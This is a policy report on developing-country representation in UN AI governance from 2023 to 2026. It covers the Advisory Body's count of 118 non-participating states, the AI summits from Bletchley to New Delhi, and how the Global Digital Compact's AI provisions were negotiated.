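# Developing-country representation in United Nations AI governance, 2023–2026

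## Who builds frontier AI, who bears its risks, and what the UN can do

Since 2023 the United Nations (UN) has been creating ways for every country to take part in governing artificial intelligence (AI). That year the Secretary-General appointed an Advisory Body, which found that 118 of the 193 member states, most of which the UN treats as developing countries, belonged to none of the seven major AI governance initiatives it examined. In 2025 the General Assembly set up two bodies open to all regions: a 40-member scientific panel, which assesses the evidence on AI, and an annual dialogue, where governments discuss what to do about it. Neither can give orders to companies, and UN News (2026) describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory". It is therefore unclear whether representation in these bodies gives influence over the technology to countries that build no advanced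 AI but have to live with its effects.

### Where frontier AI comes from

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a system that qualifies one year may be unremarkable two years later. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of work, such as drafting a contract, writing software and answering a medical question, while a narrow one does a single job, such as screening photographs of the eye for diabetic damage. Frontier systems are built on what engineers call foundation models. The UN's scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026, "the Panel"), explains in its preliminary report that a foundation model learns from huge quantities of text, images and computer code, mostly by predicting the next piece or filling in a missing one. Developers then train it further, partly so that it will refuse dangerous requests.

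Building frontier AI takes an enormous amount of computation, which largely explains why so few organisations do it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public data on about 500 of these machines. The largest in March 2025, Colossus, belonged to the American company xAI. It had 200,000 specialised chips and about $7 billion worth of hardware, and needed as much electricity as 250,000 households. The cost of the leading machines had been doubling every year. If that continues, the leading machine of 2030 will cost $200 billion. Governments have largely stopped competing, and companies' share of the computing power in the data rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

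The Panel's report gives two measures of how concentrated the field has become.

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 59 | 35 | 13 |

The computing shares are rough estimates by Pilz and colleagues for March 2025. The data cover perhaps 10–20% of the world's capacity, although the researchers think the split between countries is broadly right. The shares are based on where the computers are located, which can differ from where their users are, since a ministry in Nairobi can rent time on a computer in Virginia.

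The model counts come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses a list that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand. Epoch AI chooses models that advanced the state of the art, drew many citations or had historical significance. The list is not exhaustive, and it keeps growing. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), an earlier version of the same chapter, had 50 American and 30 Chinese models for the same year. The geographic pattern is clear even without a precise count. Of the 13 models from the rest of the world, South Korea produced eight, and Canada, France, Hong Kong, Singapore and the United Kingdom produced one each, while Africa, Latin America and South Asia produced none.

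Not every notable model is at the frontier, where the field is even narrower. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average. A newcomer would also have to buy from a few suppliers. According to the Panel, several steps of the supply chain each have one company with 80% or more of the world market, including NVIDIA in AI chip design and TSMC in the manufacture of the most advanced AI chips.

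Private firms made 91% of the notable models of 2025. The Panel points out that these firms therefore make many of the decisions about safeguards and about when a model is safe enough to release. The government best placed to overrule a firm is usually its own. A risk-bearing state is one that faces harm from frontier AI and has no frontier developer subject to its laws.

Most developing countries are risk-bearing states, but the two groups are not identical. Germany and Japan are rich but also lack a developer at the frontier. China has leading developers, yet it negotiates alongside the developing countries at the UN. Wealth helps, but the Panel finds that most countries, "including many advanced economies", lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

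### Why states without developers still bear risk

Computer security is the clearest example of how harm crosses borders. In April 2026, frontier developers and large technology and financial firms began using new models to search widely used software for flaws. The Panel reports that within weeks the models had found many previously unknown ones. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, allowed a remote attacker to crash a machine by sending it two malformed packets. Another flaw had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, which is used worldwide to process video. Such software runs in countries that had no part in building the models. These discoveries help defenders because reported flaws can be fixed, and the fixes can be distributed wherever the software is used. But the developers decided who would get the models first, and offices that are slow to install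 updates remain vulnerable to any attacker with a similar tool.

A country without an AI industry would still be exposed to the gravest risks of AI. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, said in a United Nations (2026) press release that science can't currently rule out a catastrophe as AI grows more capable, whether the systems cause it by themselves or people misuse them.

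The Panel also argues that the global South is disproportionately vulnerable to misuse because it relies on foreign software, has limited capacity to resist and repair damage, and lacks data that would help systems perform well in local conditions. This reasoning is plausible, since fraud does more damage where few people can trace it, but the measurements supporting it are weaker. In one place, the Panel's source for the claim is a multilingual data set of cultural stereotypes, which concerns bias and has little to do with fraud or hacking. The Panel itself warns that evidence on AI's effects comes mainly from high-income, English-speaking settings. Some risks may be lower in poorer countries. For example, the Panel cites an International Monetary Fund analysis that found jobs in emerging and developing economies less exposed to AI.

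The case is stronger on language. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and developers train and tune their models for a small fraction of them. The Panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. Safeguards can also miss dangers that their designers didn't anticipate, and the Panel gives the example of a scam in East Africa that uses a local language and mobile money, the phone-based payment system. Errors can be as dangerous as deliberate misuse. Machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia.

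A government that finds such a fault may be unable to fix it. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes many countries as dependent on technologies they neither develop nor fully control, and as facing a difficult choice between closed American systems and Chinese models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Downloadable models give a country more independence, because it can adapt them, keep sensitive data at home and continue using them if the producer withdraws support. But anyone can also remove their safeguards, and the producer can't intervene afterwards.

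### What the General Assembly can and cannot do

Risk-bearing states have little power in the market for AI, but they have formal strength in the UN General Assembly because each of its 193 members has one vote, according to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*. A small island state's vote counts as much as that of the United States. A simple majority decides most questions, but budgetary questions, recommendations on peace and security, and a few other matters need two-thirds. Abstentions don't count in either case.

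The resolutions that a majority adopts in the General Assembly are normally recommendations. According to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a guide for organisers of student conferences, Assembly resolutions do not legally bind member states, and only Security Council resolutions can. However, a British minister told Parliament in 1988 that the Assembly can make binding decisions in certain cases, such as approving the UN's budget and admitting new members (Hansard, 1988). These cases concern the running of the UN itself, as does the Assembly's power to create subsidiary bodies. The Assembly can therefore found a scientific panel and give it a mandate, but it cannot make a company in California delay a release or hand over its test results.

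Roughly 80% of General Assembly resolutions pass by consensus, meaning that no state asks for a vote. States can join a consensus and still put their reservations on record. Sponsors work hard to reach consensus because a non-binding resolution depends on states' willingness to carry it out.

Their eagerness gives everyone else leverage, because a single formal objection blocks consensus. The United Nations' *Action Phase*, another part of the same guide, notes that many delegations use this power to extract concessions. But if an objector pushes so far that the sponsors lose patience and call a vote, it will probably lose the vote, along with any concessions it had already won. A recorded vote, which lists how each delegation voted, also shows how isolated the objector was.

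In UN bargaining over frontier AI, the cooperation of the states that host the developers matters most. Sponsors can soften a resolution to keep US support, but may end up with few demands on anyone. Or they can keep their wording and win the vote, but have no influence over the companies they were worried about.

Most developing countries negotiate through the Group of 77 and China (G77) rather than individually. The bloc was formed at the first UN Conference on Trade and Development in 1964 and kept its name as it grew. By its own count, it now has 134 members. Two-thirds of the full General Assembly is 129 countries, so the G77 could win almost any vote there if all its members voted together. Its chair can also submit draft resolutions for the whole group, so small missions don't have to draft text and find supporters alone.

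The G77's size also makes it harder to agree on a position, because the group never votes internally and all its members have to accept what it adopts. The United Arab Emirates and India have their own AI projects, while many other members have nothing comparable. Having China alongside it gives more weight to a bloc made up mostly of states that bear AI's risks, but China is also home to many of the developers whose conduct is at issue. Countries in such different positions can agree more easily on demands for money, training and access to technology than on demands for limits on what developers may do.

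### Four tests of influence

A vote or a seat on a panel has some value, and this report uses four tests to judge how much: presence, information, agenda and constraint. The tests were devised for this report and don't come from any treaty or UN resolution. The examples that follow are hypothetical.

A state counts as present if it has a representative in the room. For example, an island state meets this test if it sends one diplomat to a UN meeting on AI who reads a three-minute statement and then leaves, even if nobody listens.

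A state meets the information criterion if it can learn the facts independently. Suppose a central bank fears that a new model will help criminals write mobile-money scams in the country's main language. The state passes if its own experts, or outsiders it has reason to trust, can examine the model properly, but not if it must rely solely on the developer's safety report.

A state passes the agenda test if it can set topics. Suppose farmers in one country start asking chatbots about pesticides, and some of the answers recommend dangerous doses. If their government gets the problem onto the agenda of an international meeting where it would not otherwise have been discussed, the state passes the test, regardless of the meeting's outcome.

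Constraint, the most demanding of the four, means that a state can change what developers or their governments do. For example, a government might find that a model stops refusing dangerous requests written in the national language. After it complains, the developer might hold back the next version until it has fixed the fault, or the developer's own government might order it to do so. This counts as constraint only if the change would not have happened anyway, which is hard to prove because companies also fix faults for their own reasons.

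A state can pass one test and fail the next. The island's diplomat may go home having learned nothing about the models. The central bank may find out exactly what is wrong but have no meeting at which to raise it, and the farmers' government may get its debate without any company changing anything. A state can also pass a later test without passing the earlier ones. If its market is large enough, it could pass the test of constraint by setting conditions in its own law for selling AI there, without sending anyone to the UN.

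The Assembly can help directly with the first three tests, by opening meetings to all its members, commissioning science and choosing subjects for discussion. On constraint, it has to work through others. Chatham House says the UN process cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China but is still worthwhile, because other countries could use it to agree on common definitions, safety baselines and ways of reporting incidents. A developer might well ignore one small country's requirements, but would find them harder to ignore if dozens of countries wrote them into law.

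## The Advisory Body and its count of 118 excluded states, 2023–2024

The figure of 118 comes from the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body), a temporary group of experts that UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened on 26 October 2023. Guterres had proposed such a group in 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the time it met, several groups of governments had written their own principles for AI. Within a week, Britain opened a summit on frontier AI at Bletchley Park.

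### The members and the people they consulted

The 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. None could make commitments on behalf of a government. The Secretary-General chose them from government nominees and people who answered a public call. The co-chairs were James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, and Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for AI. Members from companies that build advanced AI also included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft. Other members came from countries that the Advisory Body would later count among the 118, including Nighat Dad, a Pakistani lawyer, and Craig Ramlal, an engineer from Trinidad and Tobago.

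This independence let the group work quickly. It produced an interim report in under two months, consulted for five months, and wrote its final report in under three months. But the members described the result as a "majority consensus" and did not expect anyone to endorse every point. No government had agreed to the seven recommendations, which included a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue.

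*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the United Nations' final report, lists 47 consultation events between January and May 2024 and gives a region for each. Fifteen are labelled "Europe", seven "North America" and two "Africa". A visit to Silicon Valley and a symposium at Stanford University, held on consecutive days in April, are listed as two events, as many as Africa has in total. The labels exaggerate the imbalance somewhat, because ten events were "Global", some of the European ones were international meetings held in Geneva, and a dialogue with the African Union was also labelled "Europe". Even so, the consultations had much the same regional imbalance that the members would soon criticise in others.

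A May 2024 survey of experts on AI risk had a better geographic spread. Of its 348 respondents, 173 were nationals of countries outside the UN's Western European and Others Group, and 67 of those were African. The invitations went out through the networks of the Advisory Body and the UN's technology envoy, so the answers reflect the views of well-connected specialists more than opinion in each region.

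In December 2023, the *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023) already described communities in the global South as "largely missing" from discussions of AI governance, but gave no figure. During the consultations that followed, people asked for a more detailed map of existing efforts and their gaps, and the count of 118 excluded states was part of the response.

The Advisory Body used the count to argue that governing AI through small groups of states was unfair and impractical. Its members argued that everyone affected by AI should have a meaningful say in its rules, and that small groups had neglected subjects important to other regions, such as access to computing power and the use of AI in armed conflict. They also argued that these groups would fail to meet their own goals, because AI incidents cross borders and a prohibition is enforceable only if the whole world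 accepts it. They conceded that selective membership made sense early on, while governments were still experimenting.

The practical argument for including the 118 states is stronger for some problems than for others. A limit on training the largest models would need the consent of very few governments, since nearly all the developers are in the United States and China, and 118 more signatures would do little to enforce it. But investigating a fraud that uses a downloaded model, or reporting a fault that appears only when a model is used in Tigrinya, requires the cooperation of the countries where the harm occurs.

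### The seven initiatives

The Advisory Body sampled seven non-UN initiatives that included countries from more than one region. The oldest are the AI Principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. According to the OECD, eight non-members, including Egypt and Peru, had also signed up to them by December 2023. The leaders of the Group of 20 (G20) large economies endorsed AI principles that drew on the OECD's that same year, 2019, so two of the seven initiatives have much the same content.

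The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, spent 2022 to 2024 drafting an AI convention with governments from other continents. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which supports research and projects on responsible AI, issued a ministerial declaration in 2022, and ministers from the Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies issued a statement in 2023. The last two items are the declaration from the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and the ministers' statement from the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024.

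The Advisory Body counted a state as a party if the state had endorsed the document that the governments issued. Belonging to the European Union (EU) or the African Union was not enough. The Council of Europe's convention did not open for signature until September 2024, so the Advisory Body instead counted the states that had helped to draft it.

The table gives the full distribution. The final report names only the seven states at the top, but the participant lists of the seven initiatives identify the others, and counts from those lists match the report's totals at every level.

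| Initiatives joined | States | Which states |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, United Kingdom, United States |
| 6 | 2 | Australia, Türkiye |
| 5 | 5 | Israel, Mexico, Netherlands, South Korea, Spain |
| 4 | 7 | Argentina, Brazil, India, Ireland, Singapore, Switzerland, Ukraine |
| 3 | 10 | Chile, Indonesia, New Zealand, Saudi Arabia and six EU members |
| 2 | 23 | China, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Rwanda and 18 others |
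| 1 | 21 | Egypt, Russia, Senegal, South Africa and 17 others |
| 0 | 118 | Mostly in the global South |

China, the only serious rival to the United States in frontier AI, had joined two of the seven initiatives, the same number as Kenya. The number of initiatives a state had joined is therefore a poor measure of its power over the technology.

The states that had joined nothing included 48 of the 54 in Africa, 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Belarus was the only one among the 23 Eastern European states, and there were none among the 29 in the Western European and Others Group. The six African states that had joined anything were Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa.

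Most of the 118 absent states had small AI industries, but the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*, a set of draft slides about the Advisory Body's work, places nine of them among the "top-60 AI nations". The slides do not identify the ranking.

### How much the number depends on the sample

The last column shows how the figure would change if each initiative were left out in turn. It gives the number of states that joined none of the remaining six.

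| Initiative | States taking part | States in none without it |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles, 2019 | 46 | 120 |
| G20 AI principles, 2019 | 19 | 120 |
| Council of Europe drafting group, 2022–2024 | 56 | 134 |
| GPAI Ministerial Declaration, 2022 | 28 | 119 |
| G7 Ministers' Statement, 2023 | 7 | 118 |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 | 118 |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | 27 | 118 |

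Dropping the G7 statement would leave the count at 118, even though 186 states were not party to it, because all seven G7 members had joined the other six initiatives. Dropping either Bletchley or Seoul would also leave the count at 118, because every state on the dropped list is on at least one of the other six. Dropping both summits would raise it to 123, because Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and the United Arab Emirates had joined none of the other five.

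Only the Council of Europe makes a large difference. Without its drafting group, the number of Eastern European states that had joined nothing would rise from one to 11, out of 23. Europe's nearly perfect attendance therefore owes a lot to the inclusion of the Council's convention in the sample. The convention counted as interregional because the Council let outsiders join the negotiations. The sample excluded purely regional work, such as that of the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

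The rule about regional organisations also affected Africa more than Europe. Every EU member had helped to draft the Council of Europe convention, so the rule put none of them on the list. The African Union joined the G20 in September 2023. If its seat had counted for all its members, 48 African states would have left the list and the total would have been 70. The Advisory Body's choice not to count it this way is more sensible, because the G20 adopted its principles four years before the African Union joined and most African governments had no direct part in them.

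Adding UN texts would have changed the result far more. In 2021 the UN Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. The only UN members outside UNESCO at the time were Israel, Liechtenstein and the United States, all of which had joined at least one of the seven initiatives. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, one on safe and trustworthy systems and one on building capacity. Counting any of these texts would nearly eliminate the gap. The size of the remaining gap would depend on whether a state that stays silent while others reach a consensus counts as endorsing the text.

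The Advisory Body was open about excluding these UN texts, and its reason was defensible. It wanted to measure how many states took part in initiatives outside the UN, and the UN texts, which cover all states by design, would not have helped. There is some circularity in a UN group excluding the UN's own work, finding a gap, and then recommending that the UN fill it. But the UN texts were only recommendations, and they did not give any government a place at the Bletchley summit. The figure is a sound measure of participation in seven non-UN initiatives, but it does not show that 118 governments had never taken a position on AI.

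The word "excluded" is also stronger than the evidence supports. The G7 is closed to new members, and summit hosts choose whom to invite, but any government could adhere to the OECD's principles. The Advisory Body acknowledged in its final report that several of the other initiatives were also somewhat open, though its members doubted that this would bring in enough countries fast enough. A count of signatures doesn't show whether a missing state was not invited, had no official to spare, or read the text and saw no reason to sign.

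### Four summits and a smaller gap

Two more AI summits followed those at Bletchley and Seoul, and they allow the count to be updated. The Bletchley summit had the narrowest subject. According to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), 28 countries and the EU agreed there that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul, 27 countries and the EU went further and promised to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that could help someone make a chemical weapon or could evade human oversight. Sixteen companies had signed their own safety commitments the day before. China took part in Seoul in person, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but is not among the signatories.

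France invited many more countries to Paris in February 2025. The list of signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 57 UN member states, the Vatican, the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain did not sign. Reuters reported that the United States gave no immediate reason, while a spokesperson for the British prime minister said Britain would only ever sign what was in its national interest.

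The fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in the global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The United States, Britain and China all endorsed its declaration. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 states, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. That is more UN members than the 75 reached by all seven initiatives in the Advisory Body's count combined.

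The summit texts became milder as the number of signatories grew, and none of the three imposes obligations on developers. In Seoul, the signatories agreed to propose risk thresholds before the next summit. The Paris signatories commended the earlier summits and took note of their voluntary commitments, but most of their statement concerned access, jobs and energy. In New Delhi, governments recognised the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and took note of a series of voluntary platforms and guidelines.

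The agenda moved towards what developing countries wanted from AI and away from what the developers' own governments might have to restrain. The government of Mozambique or Bangladesh might reasonably see this as progress. The Advisory Body had found access to computing power and help with skills missing from the clubs' agendas, and the New Delhi declaration gave both a section of their own. The use of AI in armed conflict was also on the Advisory Body's list of missing topics, but the declaration does not mention it.

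Five of the 118 states signed the Paris declaration: Cambodia, Djibouti, Kazakhstan, Morocco and Thailand. Twenty-nine endorsed the New Delhi declaration, among them Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Iran, Nepal, Paraguay and Tanzania. Three states joined both, so 31 of the 118 have now joined at least one. If the two declarations are added to the seven documents the Advisory Body counted, 87 states have joined none of the nine.

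| UN regional group | Members | In none of seven, 2024 | In none of nine, after New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 39 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 44 | 29 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 18 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 193 | 118 | 87 |

The share of UN members outside every initiative fell from 61% to 45%. Asia accounts for almost half of the improvement, partly because the host had many neighbours to invite. Africa improved least in proportion among the three regions where most states had joined nothing. Of its 54 states, 39 are still outside every initiative, including Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Ghana. The most notable Asian states still outside are Malaysia, Pakistan and Viet Nam.

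The figure of 87 is a maximum for these nine documents, because states can still join some of the older initiatives and new members can lower the number but not raise it. GPAI, for instance, merged its work with the OECD's in July 2024, and the OECD notes that Malta and Saudi Arabia joined the partnership in February 2026. These changes don't affect the count, because both states had already joined other initiatives in the sample. The treatment of regional organisations matters more. If the African Union Commission's signature in Paris counted for all African states, the number would fall to 48 worldwide.

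Part of the fall is automatic, however, because adding a document to the sample can never raise the count. Joining one declaration also does not commit a state to the next. South Africa and Nigeria signed in Paris but are missing from the New Delhi list, as is Argentina, which had joined four of the original seven initiatives. In total, 103 UN members are absent from the New Delhi declaration.

### How later texts changed the claim

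The Advisory Body wrote that 118 countries were parties to none of the sampled initiatives, and warned that its survey of governance arrangements would probably be out of date within months. Later writers repeated the number without these qualifications.

In its report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that 118 countries "are not engaged" in major discussions of AI governance. It credited the figure to UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD), although the Advisory Body had done the counting. Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) then repeated the claim. The present tense makes a 2024 count sound current, but by 2026, 31 of the states had endorsed a summit declaration. The count also covered seven documents, a much narrower category than "discussions". The General Assembly had created the Panel in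 2025, after negotiations open to every UN member.

A 2026 article from Fudan University in Shanghai gives an even stronger version, in which the 118 states have not participated in any influential international process. It also reverses the order of events by saying that Guterres set up the Advisory Body to change this situation. The Advisory Body produced the number itself, nearly a year after it began work, from a sample that included a statement from May 2024.

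The exaggeration could hurt the states it is meant to help. A government that believes 118 countries take no part in discussions will see any meeting that seats them as a large gain in their influence. But a seat is a smaller change if those countries were already voting on UN texts and signing declarations, and what they can do in the meeting matters more than whether they are seated.

### Signing and shaping

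The count does not distinguish parties that wrote the first draft from those that added their names at the end. The final report does not state this problem directly, but it says that selective clubs keep countries out of "agenda-shaping, relationship-building and information-sharing", which happen mostly before there is anything to sign. Of the seven items in the sample, only the Council of Europe's drafting group records who took part in the writing.

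The Advisory Body counted the ministers' statement from the Seoul summit, which 27 states backed, including Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. National leaders had agreed a separate declaration the day before. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) names only ten states and the EU as parties to it. Of the ten, only Singapore belongs to the G77, and none is African or Latin American.

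A missing signature can be just as misleading. China joined the safety discussions at Seoul, yet it is counted the same way as a state that did not attend. Signing in Paris gave Djibouti no more say over frontier models, and the United States lost no influence by not signing, because the companies that build them remained under American law. A state with that much power can shape the outcome by refusing to sign, while a risk-bearing state that refuses will usually just be absent.

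A signature is therefore weak evidence that a state was present, and very weak evidence that it could set the agenda. The New Delhi declaration shows how little time some signatories may have had to influence what they endorsed. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) shows that a revised draft, with a blank space for the number of countries, was already circulating among EU governments on 10 February, nine days before the date on the final text. Other governments may well have received it too, and some may have sent comments that changed it. But Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala cannot have affected the wording by endorsing it, because they joined after 21 February, when the summit had already adopted the declaration, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). A count of parties still moves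 Bangladesh and Guatemala out of the excluded group and gives each the same weight as India, which hosted the summit.

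## The Global Digital Compact and the proposed AI fund, 2024–2026

Between March and September 2024 the General Assembly adopted three texts that dealt with civilian AI. All UN members could join the negotiations, including the 118 on the Advisory Body's list. The United States led the first, a resolution on safe AI. China led the second, on capacity-building, the UN's term for helping countries acquire skills, equipment and institutions. The third was the Global Digital Compact, a broader agreement on digital technology, which the Assembly annexed to its Pact for the Future on 22 September. The Compact committed governments to creating the scientific panel and the dialogue. Early drafts also included plans for a $100 million AI fund, but in the final text governments only asked the Secretary-General to suggest ways to raise money.

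### An American resolution and a Chinese one

The United States presented its draft with 54 other sponsors, among them Brazil, Kenya, South Africa and Zambia. The American representative said the United States had engaged with over 120 countries to craft the text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. Lederer's (2024) *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* reported that the final list of 123 co-sponsors included China. The Assembly adopted the text as resolution 78/265 on 21 March without a vote.

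Much of the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) concerns how governments should manage AI at home. It encourages them to promote testing systems before release, channels for reporting faults and incidents, and labels for AI-generated content. It also calls on states to stop using systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. For developing countries, it seeks funding, training, better infrastructure and technology transfer, but it names no sum, donor or deadline. Any transfer would be "on mutually agreed terms", so the owner of a technology can refuse.

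China's draft followed in June. Its first sponsors included Cuba, Egypt, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan, according to the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024). Equatorial Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone were early sponsors of both drafts. More than 140 countries eventually sponsored the Chinese text, which the Assembly adopted by consensus, with American support, as resolution 78/311 on 1 July. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told reporters that China had acted because the AI gap between North and South was widening and because it wanted to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI.

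The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) encourages states that can afford it to offer training, joint laboratories and AI centres. It also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". Fu argued that American policy did not foster such an environment, because the US Treasury had just proposed restricting American investment in Chinese AI and computer chips. The earlier American resolution contained the same phrase, but this evidently did not restrain the US government, since the Treasury proposed its rule three months after the Assembly adopted that resolution.

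Both resolutions support developing countries' "effective, equitable and meaningful participation and representation" in international work on AI governance. This wording has some value because UN negotiators often reuse language that everyone has already accepted. The rivalry between the two sponsors may have helped developing countries gain this recognition, since each sponsor wanted as many of them as possible to back its resolution, but it did not produce any money. The only task with a deadline in either resolution is a report by the Secretary-General on the challenges developing countries face, to be written "within existing resources".

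### What became of the seven recommendations

The Advisory Body released its seven recommendations on 19 September 2024, three days before the Assembly adopted the Compact. By then negotiators had been working on the Compact's AI section for months, and a spring draft already included a panel, a dialogue, a fund and an office. Because the recommendations and the Compact were developed in parallel, a difference between them does not always mean that governments read a proposal and rejected it.

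The table compares the United Nations report's recommendations with the Compact's final wording on AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, reproduces most of that wording in *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*.

| Recommendation | Provision in the Compact | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel with annual reports, quarterly digests and special reports on new risks | A panel "with balanced geographic representation", but no reporting schedule | Adopted, with the details left for later |
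| Policy dialogue twice a year, where states could share serious AI incidents | A Global Dialogue "in the margins of existing relevant United Nations conferences", with no set frequency and no mention of incidents | Weakened |
| Standards exchange with a register of definitions and standards | A call for standards organisations "to collaborate" | Dropped |
| Network of capacity centres affiliated with the UN | A promise to "leverage existing" mechanisms and encourage partnerships | Weakened |
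| Global fund for AI | A request for "innovative voluntary financing options" | Deferred |
| Global framework for AI training data | A working group on data governance in general | Deferred |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | A request for a proposal for an office to coordinate digital work | Deferred, then created with a wider remit |

The working group on data belongs to the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development. *Global Digital Compact* (2025), published by South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, reports that among the proposed new institutions, governments most strongly opposed the digital office because they feared it would duplicate the work of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The General Assembly nevertheless approved the office in December 2024. In January 2025, the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy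 became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, with a similarly broad digital mandate and responsibility for following up the Compact.

The panel and the dialogue could not start until the Assembly had negotiated their terms, which it did in 2025. The Compact is not legally binding, and it creates no way to enforce its call for technology companies to be more transparent and accountable.

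### What the negotiators wanted

Sweden and Zambia led the talks on the Compact. The South Centre describes a dispute over who should govern digital technology. Developing countries wanted governments to govern it together, with the UN at the centre. Developed countries preferred a "multi-stakeholder" approach, which gives companies, engineers and civil society a role alongside governments, and they resisted new UN bodies, including those the Advisory Body proposed. The two groups also disagreed on older issues such as technology transfer, intellectual property and preferential access to finance.

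The G77 had an existing UN process to defend, the World Summit on the Information Society, which had set the UN's agenda for digital development two decades earlier. According to Digital Watch's *Summary of 29 February 2024 GDC consultations* (2024), the group asked for a clear reference to the summit in the Compact. Developing countries could reasonably fear losing ground, because South Centre judges many of the summit's commitments to be broader and more ambitious than the Compact's.

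The United States and the European Union argued for rules based on human rights, while China and Russia promoted state control over each country's internet, according to CEPA's *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China for Now*. CEPA, a Washington think tank, counts the references to human rights law in the final text as a victory for the West. But China, Russia and the United States were among the governments that rejected one draft, according to Devex's *Who will control the internet*.

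Consensus on the Compact was weak. The chairs put the text under a silence procedure, under which they treat a draft as agreed unless a government objects by a deadline. More than ten states objected before the summit, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024). Russia proposed an amendment to the whole Pact on the day of adoption, and both Russia and Argentina later dissociated themselves from the Compact. South Centre notes that within months some members were reluctant to repeat the Compact's wording in new resolutions.

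Most of these accounts deal with the internet and human rights and contain little about AI, so the successive drafts are better evidence. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* began as a "zero draft" in the spring of 2024. The chairs then circulated a first revision in May, a second on 26 June and a third, *GDC Rev 3*, on 11 July.

| Draft | UN's role in AI governance | Scientific panel | Fund |
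|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | "central" | Reports every six months, early warnings if necessary | Target of $100 million at launch in 2025 |
| May | "vital" | Reports, no schedule | Initial $100 million |
| 26 June | "critical" | Annual reports, balanced geographic representation | Fund without a sum |
| 11 July | "important" | Balanced geographic representation, no schedule | No fund, only "innovative financing options" |

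The commitment to representation grew stronger over these months. The zero draft did not require geographic balance on the panel, but by late June the text called for "full and equal representation of all countries, especially developing countries". Over the same period, the drafts dropped the fund and the panel's duty to give early warnings.

The safety provisions also became weaker. Until June, the drafts committed governments to supporting compatible "safety standards as well as risk management". In July the chairs replaced this with "sharing best practices and promoting common understanding", which remained in the final text. The final text also omitted the July draft's statement that the panel's work could inform the dialogue.

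Comparing drafts can't show which government asked for each change. Developing countries, and not only rich ones, may have wanted weaker safety language, since a safety standard written by others can shut a poorer country's products out of a market. The changes do show that governments found it easier to agree on who should be represented than on what the new bodies should do or who would pay for them.

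### From a fund to a list of options

The fund in the zero draft had four purposes: better data sets, computing power for adapting existing models to local data, training, and AI projects that served the UN's development goals. Governments, companies and charities would contribute voluntarily. According to Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact*, delegations were interested but asked what a new fund would add and what it would cost, and they generally preferred to strengthen existing mechanisms.

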